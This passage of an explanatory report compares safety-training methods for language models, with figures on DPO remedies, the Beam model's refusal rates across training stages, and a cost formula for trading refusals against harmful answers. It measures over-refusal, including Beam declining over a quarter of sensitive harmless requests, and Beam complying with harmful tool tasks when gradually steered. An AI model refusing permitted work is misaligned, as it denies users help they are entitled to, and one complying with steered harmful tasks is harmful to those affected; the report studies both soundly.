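| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 89.6 | 98.0 | 93.2 | 80.4 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 96.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 88.4 | 97.6 | 94.0 | 85.6 |

*Percentages. "Harmful" is an average rate of harmful answers, and "compliance" covers WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.*

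The increase for Olmo 3 7B is small, but the increases for the other three models are substantial. DPO also made every model more willing to answer harmless prompts and raised general accuracy by 3 to 12 points. The preference data therefore had both good and bad effects, and the same kind of pair can produce both. In one example, the chosen answer is a crude comic story and the rejected answer is a refusal. Preferring the story may be reasonable, but the model can also learn a broader preference for complying.

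Removing pairs looks like the better remedy to try first. In all four cases, the resulting model gave no more harmful answers than the model before DPO and complied more often. It also kept nearly all the gain in general accuracy. The added term produced the fewest harmful answers but reduced compliance more, especially in Olmo 3 7B. The table uses the best setting of each remedy, so a developer who picks a setting in advance should expect somewhat weaker results.

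### Beam's safety training and results

Reflection released Beam in November 2026. Safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the reinforcement learning mix for its alignment teacher. Reflection dropped tasks that the fine-tuned model already handled reliably, so training concentrated on the remaining failures.

A language-model judge classified each answer as answering, refusing or pivoting, and pivots counted as refusals under the pass-or-fail rule described earlier. The judge received different context for each kind of task:

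- For a conversation with several turns, it received the earlier turns.
- For a jailbreak, it received the original request, as mentioned earlier, which helps when the attack is encoded or buried among harmless questions.
- For a task with tools, it received the earlier turns and a description of the unsafe action.

As the first section mentioned, reinforcement learning changed harmful refusal by +8.3% and harmless compliance by −10.5% in relative terms. Distillation then changed them by −4.4% and +9.9%. Working back from the final rates gives approximate figures for the earlier stages:

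| Stage | Harmful requests refused or pivoted | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 86% | about 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 93% | about 74% |
| Distillation (released model) | 88.9% | 81.5% |

Overall, the refusal rate on harmful requests rose by about 3 points, and compliance with harmless ones fell by about 1.4. A developer who tested only the teacher would have expected a much more cautious model. Model size also mattered. In an earlier iteration, increasing it from 100 to 501 billion parameters with the same data and recipe cut over-refusal by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

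The final rates come from Reflection's own test, which covers 15 kinds of harm with 100 human-written conversations each. People labelled every request on a four-level scale:

| Request | Desired response | Beam's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answer | 87.7% |
| Sensitive but harmless | Answer | 70.8% |
| Ambiguous but harmful | Refuse or pivot | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse or pivot | 94.7% |

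The two middle rows are the most informative, because most models handle the obvious cases. Beam refuses or deflects more than a quarter of the sensitive requests it should answer.

Not all of the remaining 11.1% of harmful requests received harmful answers, because the test counts any attempt at an answer as a failure, even if the model leaves out the dangerous details. The test also accepts any pivot on a harmful request, without grading how useful the alternative is. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 91.5% of 600 answers, which is good, but its errors could still be larger than the differences between some models.

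Beam had the highest overall harmful-refusal rate of the models tested, but results for single categories are less certain. On biological weapons it scored 83.3%, behind another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, at 87.4%. The margin of error on Beam's figure is roughly 6 to 9 points, depending on how many turns in the longer conversations were harmful, so the order could easily be due to chance.

Refusing in conversation also does not guarantee safe behaviour with tools. When a simulated user gradually steered the model towards a harmful task, Beam complied in 14.5% of cases, compared with 4.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 7.0% for Kimi K3, although both refuse less than Beam in conversation.

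### Comparing a safer model with one that refuses less

Two models are easy to compare when one gives fewer harmful answers and refuses fewer harmless requests, and both differences are larger than the margins of error. Otherwise, developers often plot the two rates against each other. A model is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other tested model beats it on one rate without doing worse on the other.

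Being on the frontier is a weak reason to choose a model. Beam is on it automatically because no other tested model refuses a larger share of harmful requests, and a model that refused every request would be on it for the same reason.

A stricter baseline is random refusal, because a safety method that can't beat it has only made the model refuse more. If Reflection had made the fine-tuned Beam model refuse 10.5% of all requests at random, harmless compliance would have fallen from about 83% to 74%, as it did in reinforcement learning, but harmful refusal would have risen only from 86% to about 87%. The trained teacher reached 93%, so it had learned to direct its extra refusals toward harmful requests.

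It is also better to compare training methods across several settings than at one. Bhalla and colleagues varied the weight on their added term, which moved each model along a curve from more compliant to more cautious. With a curve for each method, a developer can compare harmful answers at the same over-refusal rate. If the curves overlap, the methods may be equally good, and the apparent difference comes from the chosen weights.

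When the choice is between two finished models, someone has to decide how many unnecessary refusals are worth one prevented harmful answer. Let p be the harmful share of the sensitive-looking requests that the model will receive. The safer model is the better choice if one harmful answer costs more than

(1 − p) · (extra over-refusal) / ( p · (harmful answers avoided) )

unnecessary refusals. Two versions of Qwen3-8B described earlier make a good test case. ThinkSafe's gave harmful answers to 5.6% of harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. The version that López-Ávila and colleagues trained on political refusals alone had rates of 0.14% and 74%. If a tenth of the sensitive-looking requests are harmful, the second model is better only if a harmful answer is at least 120 times as costly as an unnecessary refusal. If half are harmful, the figure falls to about 13.

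For most subjects, 120 refusals is too many, and ThinkSafe's version would be the better assistant, but that many could be well worth accepting when the harm is detailed help with biological weapons. A developer should therefore make this comparison separately for each kind of harm, which requires far more test prompts per category than most current benchmarks contain.
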